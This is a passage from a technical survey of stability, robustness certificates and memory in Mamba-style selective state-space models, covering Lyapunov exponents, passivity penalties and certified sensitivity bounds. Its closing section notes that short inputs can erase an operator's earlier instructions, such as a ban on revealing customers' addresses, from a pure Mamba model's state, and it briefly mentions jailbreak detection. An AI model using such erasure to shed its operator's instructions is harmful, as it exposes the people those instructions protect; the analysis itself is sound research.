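In Mamba, one value of Δ_t gives each number in a channel's state a different decay factor. With decay rates from 1 to 16 and Δ_t = 0.1, the factors range from 0.905 to 0.202. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu introduced in 2024, replaces them with a single factor a_t for each group of channels, called a head. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes Mamba-2's update as the old state multiplied by a_t, an input-dependent number between 0 and 1, plus a term for the new input.

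All state numbers in a head therefore forget at the same speed. In return, the computation becomes a series of matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform very quickly, and the model can afford a larger state. (Unrolling the recurrence also gives a table of token-to-token weights like the one in an attention layer.)

A larger state may help a model use its prompt. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, measured how much language models improve when a prompt contains worked examples. Before fine-tuning, Mamba models gained 38% as much as comparable Pythia models, and Mamba-2 models gained 82% as much. After fine-tuning on instructions, the figures rose to about 81% and 132%. Halloran and colleagues note that the Mamba-2 models have a state four times as large as the Mamba models, but the two families also differ in other ways, so this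 comparison does not isolate the effect of state size.

### Stable at every step, unstable overall

An LTI recurrence decays without input if every eigenvalue of Ā has magnitude below 1. That test is not enough when the matrix changes from token to token. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* describes selectivity as turning an LTI system into a linear parameter-varying one, in which individually stable matrices can produce unbounded trajectories when the system switches between them.

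Suppose a layer had two possible transition matrices and the current token selected one:

P = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], Q = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Q is the transpose of P, and both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5. If every token selects P, the state may grow briefly but then decays, and the same is true of Q. If the tokens alternate, the matrix for two steps is

PQ = [[4.25, 1], [1, 0.25]]

The product of P and Q has eigenvalues of about 4.49 and 0.014. If the two matrices alternate, starting with P, a state at (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and then (4.5, 19.1). After 20 tokens it is more than a million times its original size.

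The off-diagonal entries cause the growth. P adds twice the second component to the first, and Q adds twice the first to the second. If only one of the matrices is applied repeatedly, the amplified value never returns to the component it came from. When they alternate, each amplifies what the other has just produced. A text that alternated between two ordinary words could make the layer's state grow in this way, even though every transition matrix has only stable eigenvalues.

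A stricter test, based on each matrix's largest singular value, detects the problem. This value is the most the matrix can stretch any vector in one step, and it is 2.12 for both P and Q. If it were below 1 for every matrix the layer could select, no sequence of tokens could make the state grow without input. A Lyapunov function that decreases under both matrices would also rule out growth, but no such function exists for P and Q.

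Mamba avoids the problem because its transitions are diagonal. Each component of the state evolves independently, so a sequence of transitions multiplies each component by the product of its own factors. Every factor has the form exp(−λΔ_t) with λ and Δ_t positive, so it lies between 0 and 1 for any token. The magnitude of each component is therefore a Lyapunov function for every possible transition. Mamba-2's single factor a_t also lies between 0 and 1, so the same argument applies.

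This protection depends on the diagonal form. A designer who lets state numbers interact, for example to make the layer more expressive, has to limit the singular values or find some other proof. The argument also covers only the scan within one layer, not the linear maps before and after it, which mix channels freely.

### A state that is a weighted average

Without input, then, the state decays. To find out how large it can become with input, Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, rewrite the recurrence for a single state number, which they call a cell. With decay rate λ, zero-order hold gives

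Ā_t = exp(−λΔ_t), B̄_t = (1 − Ā_t) B_t/λ

Substituting these into h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t u_t and writing c_t = B_t u_t/λ gives

h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + (1 − Ā_t) c_t

The two weights are positive and add up to 1, so each new state is a weighted average of the old state and c_t. Humphries and Midgley call c_t the equilibrium, because the state would settle there if the input stayed constant. Gu and Dao's gate is the special case with λ = 1 and B_t = 1.

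Each new state is an average of the previous state and c_t, so it can't lie outside the range between them. If the starting state and every c_t are between −M and M, every later state is too. This property, called forward invariance, holds for any sequence of step sizes, including one an attacker chooses. Humphries and Midgley checked both the formula and the bound with a proof assistant. The fused solver for liquid time-constant networks keeps its state in range for the same reason.

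The bound holds only if c_t is limited, and c_t is a product of two quantities computed from the input. Because B_t is linear in u_t, doubling a scan input quadruples c_t. Bounded inputs still give a bounded state, but the ratio of state size to input size has no upper limit across all inputs, so the scan alone has no finite gain of the kind L2RU enforces. The normalisation at the start of the block solves this by limiting the size of everything that follows.

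The equilibrium can also be far larger than the input when λ is small. With B_t u_t = 1 and λ = 0.01, c_t is 100. A slowly decaying cell can therefore be stable and still reach large values after many tokens.

#### The formula in the released code

The released implementations of Mamba compute something slightly different. They keep the exact transition Ā_t but replace the input term B̄_t u_t with Δ_t B_t u_t. As Humphries and Midgley show, the update is still a weighted average, but the state moves towards a larger value:

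h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + (1 − Ā_t) Ψ(λΔ_t) c_t, with Ψ(x) = x/(1 − exp(−x))

The factor Ψ is always greater than 1. At λΔ_t = 0.1 it is 1.05, so the two versions give nearly the same result. At λΔ_t = 5 it is 5.03, so a token that resets the state sets it to about five times the value that zero-order hold would give.

With the released formula, bounding the state therefore requires an upper limit on Δ_t, which softplus doesn't provide. For large inputs, Δ_t can grow in proportion to the input, so the new term in the state can grow with the cube of the input. C_t and the gate each contribute one more factor of the input, which fits the fifth-power growth reported in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*. Normalising the input limits Δ_t here as well, but a proof written for zero-order hold does not automatically apply to a downloaded model run with the standard code.

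### The Lyapunov exponent theorem

Halloran and colleagues started from the concern that rounding errors in a recurrent model might compound from token to token. Mixed precision saves time and memory by carrying out many operations with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which increases rounding error, and the official guidance for Mamba advised caution about training in reduced precision.

They proved that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba layer's recurrence is never positive, so small differences in the state do not grow exponentially. The derivative of h_t with respect to h_(t−1) is Ā_t, so over T tokens a difference in one state number shrinks by the product of the factors exp(−λΔ_t). Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives

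exponent = −λ × (average of Δ_t)

The largest exponent belongs to the number in the state with the smallest product of λ and average Δ_t. Since λ is positive and Δ_t cannot be negative, this exponent is at most zero. For λ = 1 and an average Δ_t of 0.01, a difference in the state shrinks by about 1% per token. The same argument applies to Mamba-2. A second theorem extends the result to the output, which is the state multiplied by C_t.

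The proof supports a stronger conclusion than the one stated. Because every factor is below 1, the gap between two runs of the layer that start in different states but receive the same inputs shrinks at every step, not only on average.

The average exponent can also be a misleading measure of memory. Suppose 999 tokens in every 1,000 have Δ close to zero, one has Δ = 5, and λ = 1. The average exponent is about −0.005, the same as for a steady decline of 0.5% per token. But the gap hardly changes until the token with Δ = 5, where it shrinks by a factor of about 148. In a text without such a token, a disturbance could last to the end.

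### What the experiments measured

Halloran and colleagues tested how precision affects accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They define divergence as the absolute difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a model in full precision and the same model in a 16-bit format such as FP16 or BF16. BF16 stores fewer digits than FP16 but covers a wider range. They averaged divergence over prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples.

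| Setting | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM (another transformer family) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | |
| Inference, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | |
| After fine-tuning, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| After fine-tuning, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

At inference, Mamba and Pythia diverged by similar amounts. In BF16, one Mamba model and two Pythia models changed by more than one percentage point. These results suggest, in agreement with the theorem, that rounding does no unusual damage to Mamba, but not that Mamba is more robust than a transformer.

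For the fine-tuning rows, Halloran and colleagues trained three Mamba models of up to 790 million parameters on the Alpaca instruction dataset. They trained all the weights of the reference model in full precision and compared it with models trained using 16-bit arithmetic and LoRA, which trains small additions to frozen weights. Mamba diverged less from the reference than both transformer families did, and no Mamba model changed by more than a percentage point.

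In the abstract of the journal version, Halloran and colleagues (2025) describe this as a stark contrast with transformers and attribute it to Mamba's stable recurrence. The difference from Pythia is only 0.04 points in FP16 and 0.10 in BF16. The explanation is also uncertain, because the theorem only rules out exponential growth of errors along the sequence. Transformers have no such recurrence, as Halloran and colleagues note, so the theorem is no reason to expect them to do worse. Comparing Mamba with a similar recurrent model whose exponent can be positive would test the explanation.

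The measure is coarse. If rounding made 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, the divergence would be zero. Small models also score close to the 25% that guessing achieves on MMLU, which leaves little room for their accuracy to fall. Comparing the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each next token would reveal much smaller changes. After fine-tuning, a model that has learned little from the new data will also diverge little, whatever its dynamics.

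### What the theorem holds fixed

The theorem's more basic limitation, which Humphries and Midgley point out, is that it holds Δ_t, B_t and C_t at their values from the undisturbed run. This is correct for a difference in the starting state of one layer, because the layer computes these quantities from its input and not from its own state. But Halloran and colleagues also state the result for small changes in the input, which alter all three.

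Ignoring how Δ_t depends on the input can greatly understate the input's effect on the state. Suppose a cell with λ = 1 and B_t = 1 has stored the value 1, and the value entering the softplus is z = 100u_t. At u_t = −0.05, z is −5 and the cell keeps 99.3% of its state. At u_t = 0, z is 0 and it keeps 50%. The new states are 0.993 and 0.5, so an input change of 0.05 changes the state by 0.49. With Δ_t fixed at its first value, the calculated change would be only 0.0003, about 1,500 times too small.

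In general, a small change in Δ_t moves the new state by −λĀ_t(h_(t−1) − c_t) times that change. The effect is largest when the stored value is far from the current equilibrium, that is, when the layer holds information that the current token doesn't repeat. The purpose of selection is to let the input influence what the layer retains, and the theorem therefore leaves out that influence.

The omission also affects rounding, since Halloran and colleagues say that mixed precision perturbs Δ_t as well as u_t. The harm is probably small. BF16 rounds a number by at most about 0.4%. If every Δ_t in a stretch changed by that proportion, the surviving share of a stored value would change by at most 0.0015, however long the stretch. This estimate leaves out errors in the values used to compute Δ_t. The proofs of later bounds let Δ_t vary.

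Depth creates the same difficulty even for differences in the state. A disturbed state in the first layer changes that layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so it changes the second layer's Δ_t, B_t and C_t. Text generation adds a feedback loop, because a small difference may change which token the model selects, and that token becomes the next input. A nonpositive exponent for each layer separately therefore does not establish one for the whole model. If the model uses zero-order hold and normalises its inputs, the weighted-average bound still applies in every layer, so the states can't grow without limit, but a small disturbance can still lead to very different states within those bounds.

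### The state matrix and longer sequences

The eigenvalues of A also affect whether a model trained on short sequences works on long ones. Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* using the spectral abscissa of A, the largest real part among its eigenvalues. In a standard Mamba layer, the spectral abscissa is the negative of the smallest decay rate.

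They derived a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound relies on covering numbers, which measure how many meaningfully different functions a model can represent. They used it to analyse how the spectral abscissa affects training stability and performance at other sequence lengths. Experiments on three tasks supported the analysis: finding the majority symbol in a sequence, classifying the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, and evaluating nested list operations (ListOps).

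A positive spectral abscissa might go unnoticed on short training sequences but make the state explode on longer ones. S4 had the same risk in audio generation. The released Mamba code prevents this by storing the logarithm of each decay rate, as S4D does.

A negative value close to zero can still cause problems on sequences longer than those used in training. Take a cell with λ = 0.001, Δ = 0.1 and a constant input. After 1,000 tokens, its state has covered 9.5% of the distance from zero to its equilibrium, and after 100,000 tokens it has covered almost all of it. If the training sequences were 1,000 tokens long, the later layers would receive values about ten times larger than any this cell produced in training. The state would stay within its bound throughout, but the model could still fail because it had not been trained on such values.

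## Certified bounds for trained Mamba layers, 2025 and 2026

In exact arithmetic, the state of a Mamba layer decays without input, whatever values training gives the weights. But the trained weights are needed to compute how large a particular model's state can become and how far its output can move when the input changes slightly. Three works published in 2026 set out to compute these limits.

### A fixed system on an irregular clock

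Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, proved BIBO stability by going back to continuous time. Mamba's discretised matrices change with every token, but A itself does not. Each token supplies a constant input B_t u_t, and Δ_t sets how long that input acts on one fixed system:

dh/dt = Ah + B_t u_t

The scan's hidden states are samples of this system's trajectory at the times Δ_1, Δ_1 + Δ_2 and so on. The layer therefore never switches between different dynamics, unlike the earlier example, where alternating between two matrices made the state explode.

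If exp(At) shrinks every vector at least as fast as K exp(−αt), and the norm of B_t u_t never exceeds b, then the norm of a state that starts at zero never exceeds Kb/α. In Mamba, A is diagonal with negative real entries, so K is 1 and α is the smallest decay rate. For example, if α = 0.5 and b = 2, the norm of the state never exceeds 4. If C_t is bounded, the output is bounded too.

Humphries and Midgley say this analysis covers one layer without normalisation, for inputs in a known bounded set. The normalisation at the entrance to a full Mamba block can provide such a set.

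### Layers that mix their state numbers

Cao and colleagues also treat more general recurrences, in which the state numbers interact and the fixed-system argument fails. There they use a common quadratic Lyapunov function, a single energy hᵀSh that decreases under every transition matrix the layer can select. The condition is

Ā_iᵀ S Ā_i ⪯ q² S for every selectable Ā_i, with q below 1

where S is a positive definite matrix and ⪯ means that the left side gives no larger an energy than the right for any state. The square root of the energy then falls to at most q times its old value at every token, in whatever order the matrices come.

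The choice of S can matter a lot. Suppose a layer can select any matrix [[0.5, k], [0, 0.5]] with k between −2 and 2. The unweighted energy h₁² + h₂² can grow more than fourfold in one step, but h₁² + 64h₂² always falls to about 41% of its previous value or less, because the drop in the heavily weighted h₂ term outweighs what h₂ adds to h₁. No S would work if the layer could also select the transposes, as in the earlier alternating example.

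A common S can also understate how fast a system settles. *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) describes a recurrent component that regulates a transformer's computation and reports a common S for it with q = 0.952, although no single extreme matrix had an eigenvalue larger than 0.732. Converting the energy back into ordinary length introduces another factor of 2.51, so the certificate does not prove that a state has shrunk until step 19. When the family included two further kinds of operator, no common S existed.

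For a diagonal layer, the identity matrix always works, so the certificate is easy to compute but not very informative, since any weights of this form pass the test. *MaRK* (2026) evaluates one for Hydra, a pretrained 23-layer model, allowing the logarithm of each decay rate to shift by up to 0.5. A decay rate of 1 could then fall to 0.61, and with the smallest assumed step size, Δ = 0.001, the transition factor would be 0.9994. Training affects only the margin, which disappears if Δ can approach zero.

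### Energy in and energy out

Zubić and Scaramuzza, who circulated a first version of their work in 2025, studied passivity. A passive system can store or lose energy but can't generate it. Formally, there is a storage function V(h), never negative, that grows no faster than the product of input and output, u·y. For the steering example dh/dt = −h + u with y = h, take V = h²/2. Then

dV/dt = uy − h²

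and the system loses energy at the rate h². If the loss is at least β times the squared size of the state, the system is strictly dissipative at rate β, which is 1 here. With the input switched off, a strictly dissipative system forgets its starting state exponentially, provided V lies between two fixed multiples of the state's squared size.

Passivity is a different requirement from BIBO stability. If the steering example had the output y = −h, it would still be BIBO stable, but an input held at 1 would drive y to −1, and the system would then deliver energy forever, which no finite store could supply. Engineers value passivity because two passive systems in a negative feedback loop form a passive system, even if their gains are too large for the small-gain theorem to apply.

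A token has two roles in Mamba, since it determines the matrices and also drives the state. Zubić and Scaramuzza separate these roles into a selection signal x and a driving signal u:

dh/dt = A(Δ, x)h + B(Δ, x)u, y = C(Δ, x)h

A guarantee that holds for every pair of signals x and u also covers Mamba, where the two are the same. But it is stricter than Mamba needs, because it must also hold for pairs that Mamba never produces.

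Suppose one quadratic storage function, ½hᵀQh, proves passivity for every selection. Zubić and Scaramuzza's theorem then requires, at almost every time and for every possible x,

[[dQ/dt + QA + AᵀQ + 2βI, QB − Cᵀ], [BᵀQ − C, 0]] ⪯ 0

The top-left block requires stored energy to fall fast enough when there is no input. Because the bottom-right corner is zero, a large enough u of the right sign violates the inequality unless QB equals Cᵀ exactly. For every token, the way a layer reads its state would therefore have to match the way it writes to it. Mamba computes B_t and C_t with separate weights, and nothing in its design makes them match. Zubić and Scaramuzza call the assumption strong and don't claim that trained Mamba models satisfy it.

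They use it to derive what they call irreversible forgetting. If Q assigns no energy to some direction of the state, no token can make the output depend on that direction, and the number of such directions never falls. This is relevant to working out which parts of a state can still affect the output, but it applies only when β = 0, because strict dissipativity requires Q to assign some energy to every direction.

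Their input-to-state stability (ISS) theorem drops the condition on the output. It requires Q to stay between two positive limits, the size of B to stay below a constant b_max, and

dQ/dt + QA + AᵀQ ⪯ −2δQ

for every selection, with δ positive. If Q is the identity, the conclusion becomes

size of h(t) ≤ exp(−δt) × size of h(0) + (b_max/δ) × largest input

With δ = 0.01 and b_max = 1, the state can reach 100 times the largest input.

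Mamba's diagonal A meets the decay condition with δ equal to its smallest decay rate, if time is measured as accumulated step size. The decay rate per token also depends on the smallest Δ, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The bound on B again requires normalisation. The theorem bounds the size of the state under any selection, but it does not bound how far apart the states of two runs can be when their inputs, and therefore their selections, differ.

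### Penalising violations during training

To apply the theory to a Mamba model, Zubić and Scaramuzza derived a matrix test for each token. If the largest eigenvalue of the token's test matrix is zero or negative, that step satisfies the energy inequality. During training, they penalised the average positive part of this eigenvalue.

They added the penalty to SST, a forecasting model in which a router combines a Mamba branch for long-range patterns with an attention branch for short-range ones. The model received 672 past time steps and forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. Testing these four forecast lengths on seven standard datasets, including weather, electricity use and road traffic, gave 28 settings.

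| Average over 28 settings | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean violation | 0.0358 | 0.0029 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.60 | 1.90 |
| Squared forecasting error | 0.385804 | 0.385815 |

The penalty reduced the mean violation by about 92%, with a reduction in every setting, and forecasting error changed by at most 0.018% in any run. But the largest eigenvalue fell by only 27%, so some tokens still clearly violated the inequality. The penalty therefore doesn't provide a certificate, which would require every possible token to satisfy it.

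The measured violation also depends on the storage function. The main experiments used the identity matrix as the storage matrix. With that choice, the discretised steering example at Δ = 0.1 fails the test with an eigenvalue of 0.64. It passes if the storage value is 10.5 instead of 1, so the system is passive. Zubić and Scaramuzza also let training adjust a diagonal storage matrix that started at the identity. This improved the result in all 28 settings, but the mean violation fell only from 0.002882 to 0.002877.

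On inputs corrupted with noise, spikes, missing blocks, amplitude shifts and readings frozen at their last value, the penalty improved the internal measures of passivity and state size but did not by itself improve the forecasts. This may be partly because the penalty acts only on the Mamba scan, while normalisation, the router and the attention branch also shape the forecast. Passivity also doesn't measure accuracy, since a passive model can respond mildly to a frozen sensor and still forecast the wrong value.

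A further experiment added a penalty to encourage the router to rely less on the Mamba branch where that branch's violations were large. The router used the branch slightly less, but its choices were essentially uncorrelated with the violations.

### Sensitivity that grows with length

The robustness bound of Cao and colleagues limits how far apart two runs with slightly different inputs can drift, which limits on size do not determine. Unlike the Lyapunov-exponent theorem for Mamba, it lets the step size Δ change with the input. One term accounts for the change in what each token adds to the state, and another for the change in Δ, which makes the two runs sample their trajectories at different times.

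For a single state number, a cell, the bound takes the form

gap ≤ η + 2Mλη_Δ L

Here L is the number of tokens, λ is the decay rate, and M is the largest size of the equilibrium c_t = B_t u_t/λ, towards which each token moves the state. η is the largest change in that equilibrium, and η_Δ is the largest change in Δ.

With M = λ = 1, η = 0 and η_Δ = 0.001, the sensitivity bound is 0.02 after 10 tokens and 2 after 1,000. Both states always lie between −1 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 2. Beyond 1,000 tokens, the sensitivity bound is no tighter than this limit.

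Cao and colleagues give algorithms to extract the constants from a trained model. For a diagonal layer, the decay rates come directly from A. η_Δ is at most the norm of the weights that produce Δ, multiplied by the steepest slope of the function that makes Δ positive, which is 1 for softplus. If the norm is 3, an input change of 0.01 can change Δ by at most 0.03. A bound for the whole state combines the fastest and slowest decay rates, which makes it looser. In a model that Humphries and Midgley trained, these rates were 17.14 and 0.912.

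The growth stops if Δ has a floor, meaning a positive minimum. In the example, a floor of 0.01 caps the bound at about 0.2. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (Tang, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a floor to bound how much a change in the noise at one moment can affect later predictions. But a floor limits memory. With λ = 1 and a floor of 0.01, at most 37% of a stored value survives 100 tokens. Softplus does not impose a floor, and the highest one that Humphries and Midgley could certify for one of their trained models was about 10⁻²¹.

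### Measuring the step size by ratio

Humphries and Midgley removed the growth by measuring the change in Δ as a ratio. They assume that the step sizes of the two runs differ by at most a factor exp(ρ) at every token. Their proof starts from the weighted-average form of the recurrence:

h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + (1 − Ā_t) c_t, with Ā_t = exp(−λΔ_t)

Write w(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for the weight on the new equilibrium, where x = λΔ_t. This function starts at zero and flattens as x grows. Multiplying x by a factor r above 1 therefore multiplies w by at most r, so w changes by at most (r − 1)w. Multiplying x by a factor r below 1 leaves w at least r times as large, so w changes by at most (1 − r)w. For any r between exp(−ρ) and exp(ρ), neither change exceeds (exp(ρ) − 1)w. Since Ā = 1 − w, this gives the ratio lemma:

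|Ā_t − Ā′_t| ≤ (exp(ρ) − 1)(1 − Ā_t)

where a prime marks the perturbed run. When a token hardly affects the state, changing its step size by a given ratio therefore hardly affects the transition. A fixed additive change lacks this property. If λΔ is 0.0001, adding 0.01 to it changes the transition by 99.5 times the token's whole weight.

Subtracting the two recurrences gives

h_t − h′_t = Ā_t(h_(t−1) − h′_(t−1)) + (1 − Ā_t)(c_t − c′_t) + (Ā_t − Ā′_t)(h′_(t−1) − c′_t)

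The equilibria differ by at most η. The perturbed state and its equilibrium both lie between −M and M, so they are at most 2M apart. Together with the ratio lemma, this gives

gap_t ≤ Ā_t gap_(t−1) + (1 − Ā_t)E, with E = η + 2M(exp(ρ) − 1)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous gap and E, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds E, however long the sequence or small the step sizes. Errors can't build up because each token's weight sets both how much new error it adds and what fraction of the old error it erases.

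For M = 1, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0, the bound is 2(exp(0.1) − 1), or about 0.210. Humphries and Midgley also constructed pairs of runs whose gap approaches η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), which is about 0.100 here, so the bound is at most 2.1 times the best possible. In these runs the equilibrium alternates between 1 and −1. One run takes slightly longer steps towards 1 than towards −1, and the other does the reverse. With very short steps, the first state stays near 0.05 and the second near −0.05. A numerical search over many pairs of runs found no gap above 0.100 for these values, so the best possible bound may be about 0.100, but nobody has proved this.

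Softplus satisfies the ratio condition automatically, because changing its input z by ζ changes Δ by at most a factor of exp(ζ). If Δ changes by more than a factor of 2, E exceeds the bound 2M + η that follows from the size of the states alone, so the theorem is useful only for small changes.

The released Mamba code uses a slightly different formula to write to the state, so its bound is larger and requires an upper limit on Δ. In the same example, the bound is 0.33 if λΔ never exceeds 0.1 and 1.59 if it can reach 5. The theorem also requires real transitions between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover the complex-valued state of the later Mamba-3.

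### From one cell to a block

A block has thousands of cells, and their inputs come from other trained operations. Humphries and Midgley built a certificate for the whole block by following a small change through every stage.

Normalisation makes this possible by limiting the size of each number entering the block, whatever the raw input. For a width of 64, the limit is about 7.9 times a learned scale, plus a learned offset. Interval arithmetic carries these limits through the later operations to give a range for every intermediate value, including M for each cell. Humphries and Midgley then bound how much each stage can amplify a change within those ranges, and combine the bounds.

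Tests of the method used small models with two Mamba blocks, trained on one day of order-book data for SPY, an exchange-traded fund, to forecast the price change over the next 100 updates. One version kept Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used softplus. The table gives the certified slope, the largest change in a block's output per unit change in its normalised input. The last two columns use an additive bound, like that of Cao and colleagues, instead of the ratio bound.

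| Model and block | Ratio bound, any length | Additive bound, 5,000 tokens | Additive bound with certified floor, any length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Δ, first block | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 220 million |
| Limited Δ, second block | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion | 140 million |
| Softplus, first block | 18.5 million | 359 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Softplus, second block | 14.6 million | 287 billion | 4 × 10²² |

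With limited Δ, the additive bound is tighter for only the first 8 tokens. With softplus, it is looser at every length. How much the floor helps depends mainly on the range of Δ the designer allows.

The ratio bound is a large improvement, but a slope of 9.3 million is still too large to be useful, because an input change of one millionth could in principle move the output by 9.3. To estimate the true sensitivity, Humphries and Midgley used gradient attacks to search for harmful changes on four stretches of held-out data. The certificates were 306,000 to 3.23 million times the largest slopes the attacks found. Attacks can miss the worst case, so these ratios are upper limits on how loose the certificates are.

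The attacks support the claim that sensitivity grows slowly with length. From 10 to 5,000 tokens, the slopes they found grew 1.4- to 7.3-fold, while the additive bound without a floor grew at least 445-fold. Part of the growth in the slopes came from having more positions to search.

### Where the slack arises

To find where the bound was loose, Humphries and Midgley compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced at that stage. The table shows the ratios for the first block of the model with limited Δ.

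| After this stage | Certified change divided by largest observed change |
| --- | --- |
| Scan input u | 8.2 |
| B | 134 |
| Equilibrium c | 537 |
| Hidden state h | 15,400 |
| Readout from the state | 324,000 |
| Block output | 46.5 million |

Random perturbations are weaker than attacks, so these ratios overstate the slack, especially at the end. Across the blocks, the gate and output projection together multiplied the ratio by 98 to 147, the scan by 18 to 39, and the readout by 14 to 29. Even a perfectly tight bound on the scan would therefore leave most of the slack.

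The certificate combines the worst cases for each stage. It uses the largest possible values of the state, the readout weights and the gate at once, and adds up the errors of all 128 channels in the output with no cancellation. In a real run, one input determines all these values, so they may rarely or never be extreme together, and many errors cancel.

A bound around one known input avoids most of this. The state, the step sizes and the gate then have known values, and the actual distance between a state and its equilibrium replaces the worst case of 2M. For input changes of up to 0.0001, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the slope that the attacks found. Leaving out the ratio lemma changed the local bound by at most 0.034%, because an additive change in a known Δ converts directly into a ratio.

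The local bound covers only small changes around one input, so it has to be recomputed for each new input. A monitor could do this while a model runs, but a developer could not use the bound to guarantee a limit on the model's sensitivity before deployment.

### General verifiers and real arithmetic

General-purpose verification tools can also overestimate Mamba's state. A tool that treats the transition and the input term as unrelated combines the slowest possible decay with the largest possible write, but in a real cell the same Δ sets both, so a token that writes a lot also erases a lot. In the model with limited Δ, standard interval propagation gave a bound on the state about 95 times larger than the one from the weighted-average argument. A verifier for Mamba therefore needs the weighted-average form built in.

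Other verifiers for recurrent networks either unroll the network for a fixed number of steps or search for a set that the state never leaves. Humphries and Midgley also cite Thapliyal's work on detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method propagates intervals exactly through a classifier with fixed matrices, but Thapliyal notes that it does not carry over to Mamba.

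The certificates also assume exact arithmetic. In the model with limited Δ, the rounding error of a 32-bit scan can grow to about 1,100 times the error of a single step. For an input change of one millionth, the possible rounding error exceeded the certified change in 49% of the cells in one block and 61% in the other. In the 16-bit format BF16, some transition factors round to exactly 1, so the theorem no longer applies to the computation. Humphries and Midgley's proof-assistant check does not cover the ratio lemma or the sensitivity theorem, but both proofs are short enough to check by hand.

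### Which safety claims the bounds reach

The 2026 results concern the first two of the four safety claims that papers on these networks make: that the numbers stay finite, and that small input changes have small effects.

| Result | What it covers | Claim it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIBO theorem of Cao and colleagues | One layer, for inputs in a known bounded set | Numbers stay finite |
| Robustness bound of Cao and colleagues | One layer without normalisation | Small effects, but only over short sequences unless Δ has a floor |
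| ISS theorem of Zubić and Scaramuzza | One continuous-time layer that meets the matrix condition | Numbers stay finite |
| Penalty of Zubić and Scaramuzza | The Mamba scan, on the tokens tested | None, since it certifies nothing |
| Cell theorem of Humphries and Midgley | One state number, at every length | Small effects |
| Block certificate of Humphries and Midgley | One block, for every input | Small effects, but with slopes in the millions |
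| Local bound of Humphries and Midgley | One block, near one known input | Small effects |

None of these certificates covers a whole network. Chaining block certificates would also require a bound on the normalisation at the start of each block, which can strongly amplify changes when its raw input is nearly constant. On the model with limited Δ, Humphries and Midgley found amplification of at most 3.9 for real inputs but about 653 for a constant input. A certificate that holds for every input has to allow for at least the larger figure.

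*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* outlines how to bound the sensitivity of each operation in a Mamba predictor for a controlled machine. Its stability argument requires these bounds. The block certificate computes a bound of this kind, but a slope of 9.3 million would be hard to use, because a small-gain argument would work only if the machine's response were weaker than about one ten-millionth. Even a tight bound would not show where the machine goes. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) shows a robot motion policy with stable dynamics whose path runs into an obstacle unless a separate safety filter corrects it.

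Language models pose a more basic problem because an attacker replaces words instead of making small changes to numerical inputs. The sensitivity theorem is useful only while Δ changes by less than a factor of 2. In the selective-copying example, replacing a filler token with a symbol moves z from −9 to 5 and makes Δ about 40,000 times larger. A selective layer is meant to respond that strongly to a change of token. For such a change, the theorem guarantees only that the states for the original and altered inputs both stay within their usual range.

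## Memory, state tracking and hybrid models, 2024 to 2026

Many stability results for these networks rest on contraction, in which two trajectories with the same input approach each other. Contraction also makes a network forget earlier inputs. If two texts differ only in their first sentence, a contracting layer's states for the two texts converge as it processes the shared remainder, until they no longer depend on the first sentence. With Ā = 0.9, only about 0.5% of a stored value remains after 50 tokens. A stored error fades at the same rate, so no choice of Ā keeps the value while removing the error.

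Training fixes how quickly an LTI layer forgets, whereas Mamba can change its rate of forgetting at every token. When the step size Δ is near zero, the factor exp(−λΔ) is close to 1, so the layer keeps what it has stored. *Sessa* calls this "freeze time". By its definition, the layer fails to freeze time if, for every stretch between a stored token and a later token that needs it, the average Δ is at least some positive constant c. At most exp(−λcℓ) of the stored value then remains after ℓ tokens. With λ = 1 and c = 0.01, this limit is about 0.7% after 500 tokens and 0.005% after 1,000.

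The layer computes Δ from its current input, so it can fail to keep its state unchanged through irrelevant passages when they resemble relevant ones. Filler tokens were easy to recognise in the selective-copying task, but the clause needed to answer a later question about a long contract may read like all the others.

*Sessa* proposes a design that puts attention inside the recurrence. Under its assumptions, a token's influence can fall as a power of distance instead of exponentially. But the comparison assumes that Mamba fails to hold its state nearly constant and that attention fails to concentrate on a few tokens, so it does not show how quickly a trained Mamba model forgets. The design also loses a main advantage of SSMs because its computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

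When Mamba preserves its state by making the step size Δ almost zero, its contraction rate per token, λΔ, also falls almost to zero. Humphries and Midgley's sensitivity bound still holds, but for two runs that start in different states, it guarantees only that the gap between them never exceeds the larger of the starting gap and the usual bound. A disturbance to the state can therefore last as long as the information the state stores.

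### Instructions held only in the state

Researchers have shown that short inputs can erase earlier context in Mamba models. This matters for instructions that an operator places at the start of a text, such as an instruction not to reveal customers' addresses. A pure Mamba model keeps the instruction only in its state, so if a later input erases it, the model has no other copy. A transformer still has the keys and values for the instruction's tokens, although it may give them little weight.

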